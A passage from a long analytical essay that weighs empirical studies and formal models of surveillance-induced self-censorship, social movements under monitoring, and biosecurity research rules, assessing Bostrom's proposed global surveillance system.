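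Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries using Google's published index of search volume. Independent raters had judged how sensitive each term was. According to Penney's summary, searches for certain sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent after June 2013. Tucker acknowledged many possible reasons to expect no effect at all, in a note published by Wittes (2014) in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

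*Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called the change "small but definite" and pointed out that it appeared in the United States but not in the other countries. The post responded to claims on Twitter that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which it described as a wild exaggeration. A later version of the study, summarised by Festic and colleagues, covered 41 countries and found that searches declined for personally sensitive terms as well as for those that might interest a government.

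Neither Penney nor Marthews and Tucker had a true control group, since the news reached everybody at once. They infer the cause from the timing, so any other event that affected the same topics in the same month would look like a chilling effect. Google's index is also relative, and it does not show searches that people moved to other search engines. Some people evidently did switch, since Rosso and colleagues (2020), also in Festic's summary, found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, rose sharply from June 2013. Those users could keep searching in private, which they could not do in front of a camera that sees the screen.

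The disclosures therefore likely reduced reading and searching on sensitive subjects for some months, probably by 5 or 10 per cent. Some popular accounts report a much larger drop. Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, reported that traffic to the terrorism articles "plummeted almost 30 percent". Eddington (2026), in *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, argues that social scientists have now proven what American courts dismiss as speculation. Social scientists have shown that the effect is probably real, but they have not shown that it is large.

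### Self-reports, null results and a reversal

When researchers ask people directly whether surveillance has changed their behaviour, the numbers are much higher. Eddington cites a 2013 PEN America survey of more than 520 American writers, in which one in six had avoided writing or speaking about a topic for fear of surveillance. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* describes a poll of over 2,200 American social media users, taken after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was found to have harvested Facebook data, in which 25 per cent said they had begun censoring their posts.

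These figures are compatible with the experiments because the two measure different things. A person who has avoided one subject once can truthfully say yes to a pollster, while an experiment counts only those who change their answer to a particular question on a particular day. Writers who worry about surveillance may also be more willing to answer a survey about it.

The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff has run experiments aimed more directly at political speech. Her 2016 study, as Eddington describes it, found that awareness of surveillance makes people with minority opinions less willing to express them online. Festic and colleagues summarise a later experiment, in which 540 Americans saw either a cookie notice, to signal surveillance, or a content moderation notice, to signal censorship. Both provoked negative feelings, but only the cookie notice produced chilling effects.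 If this holds more widely, people may hold back more when someone records what they say than when someone deletes it.

Other studies found little or no chilling effect. Maaß and colleagues (2024) examined Germany's NetzDG, a law that requires large social media platforms to remove illegal posts. They compared more than 7 million comments from before and after the law took effect on ten public Facebook pages run by political parties and news outlets. According to Festic and colleagues, the share of comments deleted rose slightly for two months, but neither the number of comments nor their tone suggested self-censorship. This is good evidence that a law about speech need not measurably chill it. It is weaker evidence about surveillance, because the law penalized platforms and did not have anyone monitor individual users.

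Hong Kong is a harder test, because the national security law of 2020 threatened individuals with prison. Mak, Koo and Rojas, in *Social media engagement against fear of restrictions and surveillance*, surveyed a panel of Facebook users before the law and again shortly after it. They found no direct chilling effect on political expression among the 504 respondents. Opponents of the government feared the law more than others did. But those who were more afraid managed their privacy more carefully, and those who did so were more politically active.

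Research on Twitter points the other way. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) cites work by Mona Wang and Jonathan Mayer, who found that after the law Hong Kong users deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive subjects. The two findings may be compatible. Twitter posts are public by default, whereas Facebook users can restrict a post to friends, so opponents may have withdrawn from Twitter and stayed active on Facebook. The panel study's most important finding is also a correlation, since committed activists might take more care over privacy *because* they are active. Very frightened people also had good reason not to tell an interviewer how active they were.

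If the panel study is right, though, the opponents it describes kept talking because they could choose who heard them. The high-tech panopticon could silence such people, because Bostrom's tag would record their conversations whatever their privacy settings were.

### A model of boldness and punishment

Fear affects people differently. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest built a mathematical model of who speaks and who keeps quiet. Each person in it weighs a benefit against an expected penalty, like the chemist in the earlier example, but also chooses how much to dissent.

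In the model a person would like to express an amount of dissent δ, between 0 and 1, and actually expresses an amount *a*, which is never more than δ. The authority chooses its tolerance τ, the most dissent it allows without punishment. It also chooses the severity of its punishment, ψ, and its level of surveillance, ν, which runs from 0 to 1. The chance that it notices what someone does is

ν + (1 − ν) × *a*

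Even with no surveillance (ν = 0), the authority is certain to notice the loudest dissent, such as leading a mass rally. With perfect surveillance (ν = 1), it notices all dissent, including a remark to a friend.

Take first the case in which every offence carries the same penalty ψ. A person's boldness β is the weight they give to acting as they wish, relative to avoiding punishment. Someone who wants to go beyond the limit can stop at τ and be safe, or can say everything they want to. Going partway is never best, because once a person has crossed the line, the benefit and the expected penalty both rise in a straight line. Saying everything is worth β × (δ − τ) more than stopping at the limit, and brings an expected penalty of ψ × (ν + (1 − ν) × δ). Solving for δ shows that the person speaks out only if

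δ > (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

and only if the bottom line is positive. People whose desired dissent is no greater than τ *comply*, and lose nothing by it. People above the threshold *defy* the authority. Everyone in between *self-censors*, cutting their dissent down to τ.

As an example, the table shows how much dissent people with a boldness of 2 express when they face a tolerance of 0.2 and a severity of 1.

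| Desired dissent | No surveillance | Surveillance of 0.5 | Perfect surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

More surveillance silences people with moderate grievances. It has little effect on people with the strongest grievances, whom the authority would have noticed anyway. Severe punishment can silence them too. Once its severity ψ exceeds β × (1 − τ), which is 1.6 here, nobody with boldness β defies the authority at any level of surveillance.

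The results change if the penalty grows with the offence, so that a person pays ψ × (*a* − τ). A small offence is then both less likely to attract notice and cheaper if it does. As long as surveillance is imperfect, people with moderate grievances say what they want, and those with stronger ones hold themselves to a ceiling of

½ × [τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ)]

or to τ itself, if that is higher. With surveillance at 0.5 and the other values as before, raising the severity from 1.9 to 2.1 lowers the ceiling from about 0.65 to 0.55. With perfect surveillance, the same small increase takes these people from complete frankness down to 0.2, because all that matters then is whether boldness is at least as great as severity. An authority that misses some offences leaves room for partial dissent, and one that misses nothing takes that room away.

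It follows that for any finite population, some policy can silence everyone. If the authority tolerates nothing (τ = 0), sees everything (ν = 1) and sets a fixed penalty, a person speaks out only if β × δ is greater than ψ. A penalty at least as high as the population's highest β × δ is therefore enough to do this. If the penalty instead grows with the offence, ψ must exceed the highest boldness. In both cases nobody offends, so the authority never has to carry out its threat.

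This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the model puts no limit on how severe punishment can be and assumes that everyone believes the threat and that each person's boldness is finite. Real governments reach a point where they have no worse punishment to threaten, and some political dissidents have been as hard to frighten as Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that starts with a random policy and adjusts it by trial and error. In each round it alters one of its three settings slightly and keeps the change unless the combined burden of dissent and punishment goes up. In one run, with 100,000 people, the authority at first became more lenient, because punishing nearly everyone would have been too great a burden. By about round 250 it allowed all dissent. It then tightened the limit on dissent step by step while raising surveillance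 and the severity of punishment. The most vehement dissenters moderated their dissent slightly at first, then more as the limit fell, and by round 5,000 almost all dissent had gone. A round stands for days or weeks, so the process would take between about 14 years and a century.

In bolder populations the authority usually settled on tolerating everything, because early defiance made each step towards repression too burdensome. Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026) quotes Stephanie Forrest, one of the three researchers, as surprised at how effectively small amounts of boldness delayed self-censorship. It also notes that the model leaves out people who support the authority, and that the researchers have no data to test it against, because nobody knows what people would have said without the authority. They offer examples instead, including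 the fall in Wikipedia traffic that Penney found, but many other theories would also predict that fall. The model also treats punishment, but not surveillance, as a burden on the authority.

Tolerance (τ) is the most useful setting to look at for Bostrom's system, which would officially tolerate all lawful dissent. If τ is 1, everyone in the model says whatever they like, even under perfect surveillance. But people in the model act on their own estimates of the three settings, so those who suspect the real limit is lower than the official one will censor themselves. A later government that wanted to suppress dissent would also inherit perfect surveillance, and would have to change only the other two settings, which it could do by decree.

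### From reminders to constant monitoring

None of these studies compares a monitored society with an unmonitored one. Karpa's control group lived under the same government as the other participants, and the Swiss participants already felt watched when they read the plain articles. The experiments therefore measure only the added effect of a reminder of surveillance. Any silence common to both groups cancels out, and it could be much larger than the measured effects. About 30 per cent of Karpa's control group would not say whether protest was justified. Presumably some had no opinion and others were afraid, but the experiment cannot show how many were in each group.

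The setting may also hide some of the effect. In focus groups after the Swiss experiment, some participants said they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university that ran it, and none thought they had held back more in the study.

But experiments that remind people of surveillance may also overstate how much it silences them. Respondents answered minutes after the reminder, when surveillance was still on their minds. People also lose nothing by declining to answer a survey question but may lose a great deal by giving up a cause, so casual remarks should disappear sooner than serious opposition. Even straight after reading that the government might be watching, about two-thirds of Karpa's respondents said whether they thought protest was justified. They risked little by answering, however, and organising a protest in Kazakhstan is far more dangerous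 than approving of one in a survey.

It is also unclear from the studies which kinds of lawful speech a *narrow* monitor would discourage. In Kazakhstan, the reminder had its clearest effect on the question about protest and none on the one about working hours, which fits a fear of punishment for particular opinions. The Swiss effect did not differ detectably between topics, including harmless ones such as a person's Netflix history, which fits a broader fear of exposure. But the Swiss articles described data collection with no clear limits, and Kazakhstan's government has used its powers against critics. Nobody seems to have tested a monitor that people believed was looking only for weapons.

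It is also uncertain whether the effect fades. Sören Preibusch studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and use of the anonymous browser Tor up to January 2014, and found that the new privacy habits "faded quickly" (quoted by Penney). Penney's own data suggest a decline lasting at least 14 months, but only when the Hamas article is excluded. In the Swiss experiment, comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points between the first prompt and the last, more than a single surveillance article reduced it. Comfort with disclosing personal information fell over the same period. Either trend could have occurred because participants grew used to the study.

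A theoretical account that Karpa cites predicts that people recover as surveillance becomes less noticeable. News stories fade, and most people can go months without a reason to think about the NSA. Bostrom's tag would be much harder to forget, although someone who wore it for ten years without a single query might well get used to it and stop thinking about it.

Even that would not show whether speech had recovered. People who no longer react to reminders may have gone back to saying what they think, or they may have stopped so long ago that a reminder can't silence them further, which is Karpa's ceiling effect. A short experiment would give the same result in both cases, so researchers need evidence from places where real monitoring lasted decades, such as studies based on secret police archives.

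## New social movements under monitoring with no exit and no end

Movements for moral change usually begin with a few people doing or saying something that most others condemn. The experiments on self-censorship found small reductions in what people were willing to say, but they tested people one at a time. A movement grows because people respond to one another, so these small reductions might have no effect on it or might stop it.

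### Moral change that begins in private

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for leaving unconventional people alone. He argued that societies need "experiments in living" because nobody knows in advance which ways of living are best, and that people who would never try one can still learn from the results. Mill limited the argument to conduct that does not harm others.

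More recent writers apply a similar argument to people who break the law. *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, by the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike (2013), asks readers to imagine that the police in Minnesota, Colorado and Washington had caught every offender since the 1850s. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but until 2001 its sodomy laws had in effect made homosexuality a crime. Colorado and Washington had just legalised marijuana. Marlinspike doubts that voters would have made either change if nobody had ever lived in a same-sex relationship or used the drug. On this view, free debate would not have been enough, because people form their desires more from what they have seen and experienced than from discussion.

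In *Surveillance Kills Freedom By Killing Experimentation* (2018), the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes how social change happens. A few people try something in private and find it harmless, a counterculture forms around it, the counterculture becomes a political movement, and finally the law changes. Schneier accepts that publicity eventually overcame much of the prejudice against gay people, but thinks they first needed privacy to experiment and organise. He adds that under today's surveillance, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s might still be in force, because the police would have found the speakeasies and people would have talked less about the harm the ban did. Schneier and Penney go further in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), writing that if AI surveillance chills this sort of experimentation, "social progress becomes impossible".

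"Impossible" is too strong. Voters in Minnesota could also look at Massachusetts, where same-sex couples had been marrying since 2004, so perfect enforcement in one state would have left them with evidence from another. Some reforms need no illegal trial. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 by petitioning for it, without first voting illegally. Prohibition also fits the argument poorly, because much of the case for repeal concerned smuggling, gangs and corrupt police, and perfect enforcement would have removed most of those problems. The argument works best for practices that outsiders misjudge until they know someone who has tried them.

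It also combines two claims. One is that perfect enforcement prevents people from trying a new way of life illegally, and the other is that being watched deters them from trying one even lawfully, because they fear exposure or a change in the rules. Monitoring used only to enforce technology bans would affect these differently. If Bostrom's officers had enforced only those bans in 1950s Minnesota, a gay couple there would have been no more likely to go to prison unless the authorities later put the monitoring to wider use. But the couple would have known that their tags were recording them, so the threat to even the lawful parts of their life together would have begun on the first day.

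Bostrom's wording makes wider use of the monitoring easier to justify. His standard, opposition from more than 99 per cent of the population, measures how many people disapprove of an act rather than how destructive it is. In some countries in 1950, sex between men might have come close to meeting it.

### Why a small deterrent can stop a large movement

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed how two almost identical crowds can behave in completely different ways. In his model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must be taking part before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone, while a person with more to lose, such as a teacher without tenure deciding whether to strike, will have a higher threshold.

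Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will riot only once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1, and those two bring in the person at 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person at 1 is replaced with another person at 2, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody follows. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

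Monitoring would probably deter everyone a little rather than remove one person. If every threshold rises by one, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody acts. That result depends on a very artificial crowd, so the table also shows results under other assumptions.

| Crowd of 100 people | Number who join | After every threshold rises by one |
|---|---|---|
| One person at each threshold from 0 to 99 | 100 | 0 |
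| The same crowd, with some random behaviour | About 88 | About 12 |
| Bell curve with an average threshold of 25 | Nearly 100 | About 4 |
| Bell curve with an average threshold of 20 | Nearly 100 | Nearly 100 |

The random behaviour in the second row follows a formula from Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. They dropped the assumption that people know exactly when their threshold has been reached. If *T* is a person's threshold and *L* is the percentage of the crowd already taking part, the chance that the person takes part at the next step is

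1 / (1 + *e*^(0.2 × (*T* − *L*)))

Someone whose threshold is ten points above the current turnout therefore has a 12 per cent chance of taking part anyway, and people who have joined can also drop out. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness makes crowds much less sensitive to one missing person, because somebody usually fills the gap by chance. Randomness can even start a movement that has no natural instigator. But it is not enough for the crowd in the table, because raising every threshold creates a gap at every stage instead of just one.

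The bell curves, which have a standard deviation of 12.5, are more realistic. When the average threshold is 25, about two people are willing to start alone. They are still willing when monitoring raises the average to 26, but only about two others join them, and the movement stops there. If the average starts at 20, the same increase makes no difference. Slight deterrence can therefore stop movements that would only just have succeeded, while having no visible effect on those with broader support.

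The stalled crowd also shows why privacy might matter most at the start of a movement. Once 11 people are openly taking part, nearly everyone else follows, even at the higher thresholds. Four isolated activists could reach that number by persuading seven others in private and then all appearing in public together. Monitoring that discouraged those private conversations would do more damage than monitoring that made the public act a little riskier.

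Granovetter assumed that joining a riot becomes safer as it grows, because each rioter is less likely to be caught. Cameras that can identify every face in a crowd remove part of that protection, but not all of it, because a government that can identify 100,000 people may still be unable to imprison them all.

The economist Timur Kuran used a similar model to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. Opponents of a government pretend to support it until enough others have come out against it, so nobody knows how close the country is to that point. Macy and Evtushenko cite his work among the explanations for the unexpected revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Preference falsification hides potential allies from one another and hides the danger from the government. Under Bostrom's system, officers could hear private conversations that other citizens could not, so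 the government could learn of the danger while its opponents remained unaware of one another.

These are models, and Granovetter did not test his against a real movement. Nobody knows whether, or by how much, a monitor that looked only for weapons would raise people's thresholds for joining a protest.

### Membership lists in Alabama

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from the state, and a court ordered it to hand over the names and addresses of its Alabama members. The association produced most of the other records but refused to hand over the names, and the court fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the association.

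Joining the NAACP was legal, so members did not fear prosecution. But the association showed that members whose identities had become known had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Alabama replied that private citizens, not the state, had done these things. The Court answered that the citizens could act only after the state had forced disclosure of the names. A narrow monitor could produce the same result without any official intending it, if recordings of lawful meetings reached employers or neighbours.

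Alabama also said it wanted the names to decide whether the NAACP had broken a law on registering out-of-state organisations, but the justices did not think the names had any substantial bearing on that. They did not treat secrecy as an absolute right, however. In 1928 the Court had upheld a New York law requiring the Ku Klux Klan to disclose its members, and it now distinguished that case by pointing to the Klan's violence.

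The judgment is evidence that reprisals made exposure dangerous, but it does not measure how many people stayed away from the NAACP. Keeping the names secret was also not enough to keep the movement going in Alabama, because the state excluded the NAACP until 1964.

### Secret police, trust and protest

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, built one of the densest surveillance networks in history. In the 1980s about one East German in a hundred was an informer, usually someone with an ordinary job who reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) studies the effects by comparing counties on opposite sides of district borders. The central government in East Berlin decided almost everything, but the Stasi's district offices ran their own territory and recruited informers at different rates. Neighbouring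 counties could therefore have very different numbers of informers while being alike in other ways.

In surveys from after reunification, people in counties with more informers trusted strangers less. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, which is more than a third of the average density, lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations. It also reduced people's interest in politics, political engagement and intention to vote. It lowered monthly income by €84 and increased the share of time people spent unemployed. Lichter and colleagues found that the loss of trust came before the economic damage.

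The effect on trust is modest, but the study compares counties with more and fewer informers, so it leaves out any harm the Stasi did in all counties alike. The study also shows that the damage can outlast the monitoring. It is less clear that a machine would cause the same damage, because people forced to wear Bostrom's tag aren't choosing to betray their friends as informers did. Yet each tag also films whoever is nearby, so people might still hesitate to confide in one another.

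Evidence from Poland seems to point the other way. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, matched lists of secret police officers in 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia with 276 protests by the trade union Solidarność between 1980 and 1986. Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest, or 0.16 when they compared each municipality with itself over time. More officers were also associated with less sabotage, measured by how little people produced on the unpaid "voluntary" Saturdays that the regime demanded in the late 1970s.

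The police may have sent more officers to places where they expected trouble. To deal with this, Hager and Krakowski looked at where the regime had turned Catholic priests into spies. These priests helped it recruit informers, but the Church, which opposed the regime, had decided where they served. The estimate based on priests at first seemed to confirm that surveillance caused protest. But in a correction, Hager and Krakowski (2024) reported that they had left the control variables out of one of the estimate's two stages. With the controls in both stages, the effect on protest fell from 0.15 to 0.04 standard deviations per officer, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on sabotage became somewhat stronger.

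The corrected estimate is consistent with anything from a slight fall in protest to a rise almost as large as the original estimate. Surveillance and protest occurred together in Upper Silesia, but the evidence that surveillance caused protest is now weak. The case is better evidence that heavy surveillance failed to prevent protest.

Secret police do seem to prevent protest across many countries. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) covers 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010 and finds less protest when a country had a secret police force than when the same country had none. The difference was larger than the drop in protest in Poland when communist rule ended. But secret police, as the study defines them, also torture people and make arbitrary arrests, so the study cannot separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of violence.

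### What separates suppression from backlash

The two findings are compatible if surveillance works better against a movement that has not yet formed. In 1981 about 26 per cent of Upper Silesians belonged to Solidarność. These members already knew that many others shared their views, which people in Kuran's model don't know. Intimidating one member might frighten that person and anger several others, whereas intimidation before a movement has formed might frighten the only person prepared to start it.

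Hager and Krakowski offer two explanations for how surveillance could provoke protest. The first is that it made people angry. In 62 testimonies by dissidents, anger was the emotion most closely associated with words about surveillance. The second is that it made people suspect each other of being informers, and the best way to prove one's loyalty was to do something an informer would not do. One dissident went on a public hunger strike to show that he was not a spy. But surveillance also frightened people, and another dissident recalled that many were afraid even to read the underground press.

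Neither explanation applies easily to the high-tech panopticon. People don't need to prove that they aren't informers if everyone knows that the information comes from the tags. Monitoring angers people when it feels like an intrusion, and a device they have worn since childhood may stop feeling like one. A narrow monitor might produce little backlash and little suppression if it really left dissidents alone, but otherwise it could suppress movements more quietly than the Polish police did.

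Historical evidence also tends to favour backlash because researchers can count the strikes and rallies of movements that survived surveillance, but may find only a police file on a movement that was stopped after a few meetings.

### Gay activism under the Stasi

East Germany is an unusually direct test of whether people can lawfully try out a new way of life while the state watches them. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar explores the history of gay rights in Germany*, on research by the historian Samuel Clowes Huneke, East German officials had stopped prosecuting consensual sex between men by 1957. Democratic West Germany kept the Nazi version of its sodomy law and convicted more than 50,000 men under it between 1949 and 1969.

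Gay activists in East Germany began to organise in the 1970s, inspired by the movement in the West. PopMatters' *States of (Gay) Liberation in East Germany and West Germany* recounts how the Stasi infiltrated their groups and tried to break them up by sowing discord. The activists wrote to officials and met in Protestant churches, which were partly independent of the state. They reminded the ruling party that German communists had supported decriminalising homosexuality in the 1920s, and drew attention to the gay victims of Nazi camps.

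From 1985 the government granted one demand after another. It allowed gay people to serve in the military, permitted social venues and equalised the age of consent, which few countries had done at the time. In *Samuel Clowes Huneke. States of Liberation*, a review of Huneke's book, Dumančić (2024) stresses that the Stasi kept monitoring and undermining the activists during these reforms.

So intense surveillance does not make social progress impossible, and in this case it may have helped. The activists told the authorities that gay people had no inherent wish to oppose the regime or organise in churches. Stasi officers came to accept that meeting gay people's demands was the best way to keep them from turning against the state. If the Stasi had known less about the groups, it might have kept treating them as a conspiracy.

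But the activists had advantages that a global monitor could remove. Their example came from a neighbouring country that the Stasi did not control, and the churches gave them somewhere to meet. The Stasi's surveillance was also incomplete. In *East Berlin Stories*, Huneke describes an informer code-named "Franz Moor", whose reports come from four files of more than 700 pages. Huneke thinks they show a bureaucracy worried that it could not see into Berlin's gay subculture. The activists' demands also did not threaten the party's hold on power, and a campaign for free elections would have had less chance of persuading it. Huneke warns that the movement was a product of its time and place and offers no roadmap for others.

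### Exile, foreign presses and waiting

People who could not change a society from inside have often tried to change it from outside. In the 1850s Alexander Herzen printed a Russian newspaper in London that readers smuggled past the tsar's censors. After the Second World War, Polish émigrés near Paris published writers the communist authorities had banned. Many people simply left. Lichter and colleagues report that 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. After that, only about 0.1 per cent of the population got out each year.

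Exile does not always help a movement. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that the chance to leave East Germany weakened opposition there for decades, because it drew away people who might have led it. In 1989, however, a new wave of departures helped set off protests by people who wanted to stay. Exile is also less safe than it was. Mail & Guardian describes how Rwandan agents reportedly followed Paul Rusesabagina, a critic of Rwanda's government, from the United States to Dubai in 2020 and abducted him on his next flight.

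A global monitor would not necessarily end all this, because exiles need protection from their own government more than they need to be invisible. Suppose every country runs the same system but keeps its own recordings and shares only evidence of banned weapons. A dissident could still move to a tolerant country and publish there, and the government at home would not see the footage. But if all governments could search a common archive, emigrating would give a dissident little protection. The fourth premise of the argument therefore depends more on who can use the recordings than on how much of the world the cameras cover.

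A single world government would be more dangerous. Bostrom notes that it could reduce useful competition and diversity among states and would create a "single point of failure". Minnesota could learn from Massachusetts, and East German activists from West German ones, because different authorities had made different choices. A world authority with power over only a short list of technologies would leave most such differences in place, but one that acquired general powers could remove them.

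One problem with permanence is that records can outlast the government that made them. Penney, in Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), worries that a digital profile that follows people for ever might change how they live in general, not just what they say on particular occasions. A person deciding whether to attend a meeting would have to consider future governments as well as the present one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a government will come to power and punish people for what old recordings show. If the authorities keep recordings for 50 years, the chance that this happens before they delete them is about 39 per cent. If they delete them after a month, it is less than 0.1 per cent. Early deletion would therefore remove most of this fear, provided people believed it was happening, even if the monitoring itself were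 permanent.

The other problem is that nobody can wait for the monitoring to end. East German dissidents needed to hold out only until 1989, although few of them knew it. Movements could still succeed under permanent monitoring, but they would probably take longer. If a movement has a 4 per cent chance each year of passing its tipping point, it will wait 25 years on average. Monitoring that halved the chance would double the average wait to 50 years, and the movement would still have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding within a century. The delay would be a serious loss for the people who live and die in the meantime, but the society would eventually correct its mistake. The mistake would become permanent only if the chance fell to almost nothing, as it might if the authorities used the system to find and break up every new group.

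The premise that *nothing* makes up for the loss is therefore true only if rulers can pool the recordings and use them against dissent. A monitoring system that enforced a few bans, deleted all other recordings and left countries free to differ would preserve much of what past movements gained from exile and patience.

### The case for making everything visible

The writer David Brin draws a very different conclusion from the spread of cameras. In his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, he argues that people should stop trying to hide from the powerful and insist on being able to watch them in return. A later online essay of the same title defends the idea and applies it to Bostrom's problem. If everyone could see everyone, laboratory workers could notice a colleague preparing a deadly virus, and citizens could see what the police and politicians were doing.

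The essayist expects orthodoxy to be hard to maintain in such a society, because "there would be heretics everywhere and we'd all be able to hear them". A post on the University of Oxford's blog Practical Ethics argues that if cameras caught every offence, the public would have to repeal any law whose full enforcement it could not bear, and suggests starting with drug laws. It also recommends filming everything the police do and building a culture more tolerant of other people's eccentricities. Brin replied in a comment that such a culture already exists and people need only foster and believe in it.

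Schneier predicts the opposite, that some people would demand new laws if they had to witness all the harmless things they find immoral. Which prediction is right probably depends on how common the hidden behaviour is. If one person in 20 does something that everybody believes to be rare, universal visibility would correct the mistake at once and end the preference falsification that Kuran describes. But if only three people in a city do it, everyone else would simply learn who they are. Brin's remedy therefore suits a practice that is already widespread better than a new movement, which by definition starts small.

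Readers of the online essay raised other difficulties. One expected any real version to stop "exactly halfway", with ordinary people fully exposed while those at the top found reasons to keep their privacy. The essayist agreed that this would be a failure and said that a half-built system should be dismantled. Another reader said that seeing the police does not help much if they have all the guns, and that people in online mobs already attack others under their own names without shame. The secret ballot is a further difficulty, because it stops anyone from buying or punishing votes by making it impossible to check how people voted. The essayist lists "hyper-strong universal orthodoxies" among the possible disadvantages and thinks the risk needs investigating before anyone builds such a society.

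Bostrom's design has little of Brin's openness, since its recordings go to officers and not to the public. Publishing them would make the officers more accountable but would also let people watch their neighbours. In Alabama in 1956, public recordings would have identified members of both the Klan and the NAACP. The NAACP's members would have had far more to fear, because most of the people who could dismiss them, evict them or refuse to protect them opposed the NAACP.

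## Research that lies close to what is banned

If people mainly fear being falsely accused, a technology ban should discourage scientists more than protesters. Governments have restricted dangerous pathogens, investigated scientists and searched grant applications for objectionable topics, so there is some evidence of how researchers respond. Very little of it isolates the effect of monitoring, because the same authorities were usually also prosecuting people or withholding money, and in one case were spending far more on the research they had restricted.

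### The price of working with anthrax

In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. Congress then tightened control of "select agents", dangerous pathogens and toxins on a published list, through the USA PATRIOT Act of that year and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002. Laboratories that hold a select agent must register with the government and keep detailed inventories, and everyone with access must pass a security check.

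In 2010, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied the results by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, with Klebsiella, a bacterium not on the list, as a comparison. The total number of papers rose, as Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports, and new authors kept entering both fields. But CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act* reports that the cost per paper rose roughly two- to five-fold, measured by the number of papers per million dollars of research funding.

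That figure probably overstates the burden of the rules, because funding rose sharply at the same time. If a field's budget rises from $10 million to $100 million and its output from 100 papers to 250, the cost per paper quadruples. Some of that increase would happen without any new rules, since the extra money also pays for buildings and for projects less promising than those already under way.

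The delays are easier to blame on security. Lisa Hensley, an Ebola researcher, told The Scientist, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that in 1998 she got clearance to enter her Army laboratory in about a month. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months for background, medical and psychological checks before they could start training. She had also spent nine months trying to get one virus sample shipped to her. Some of the delay was due to the Army's own rules, which went beyond the law. A wait as long as the newcomers' would take up a quarter to three-eighths of a two-year research post.

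Clearances and inventories would slow research even if every scientist trusted the government, so most of this loss is an ordinary effect of regulation, not a chilling effect. Two of Dias's other findings look more like avoidance. After 2002, turnover increased among researchers publishing on anthrax and Ebola, but not among those studying *Klebsiella*. American and foreign scientists also wrote fewer papers together on anthrax work that the rules largely left unrestricted because it did not involve live, virulent bacteria. This decline suggests that scientists' caution extended beyond what the law required, although tighter visa rules after 2001 may also have contributed.

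Much of the research near a dangerous technology is about defending against it. The review *Pathogen Security* cites a warning by Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the select-agent policies might hinder work on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable. A permanent ban makes this problem worse because, if a vaccine or a filter could one day end the danger, rules that slow down its inventors also prolong the ban.

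### Scientists who feared an investigation

The US Department of Justice launched its China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin, typically for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. Officials openly investigated about 150 academics and criminally charged two dozen. One of those charged was Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

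Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. In their sample, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more.

In the survey, 445 people who meant to avoid federal grants also gave their reasons. The most common, given by 84 per cent, was fear of legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66 per cent worried that their Chinese collaborators would bring them under suspicion. This is the fear of legal error that Schauer described. It also shows how hard it is to separate monitoring from punishment. A disclosure form is a mild kind of surveillance, and it frightened people because an error on it could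 lead to an arrest.

The percentages are probably too high, because the respondents were not a random sample and Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. Respondents named anti-Asian violence (65 per cent) as a reason for feeling unsafe almost as often as government investigations (67 per cent).

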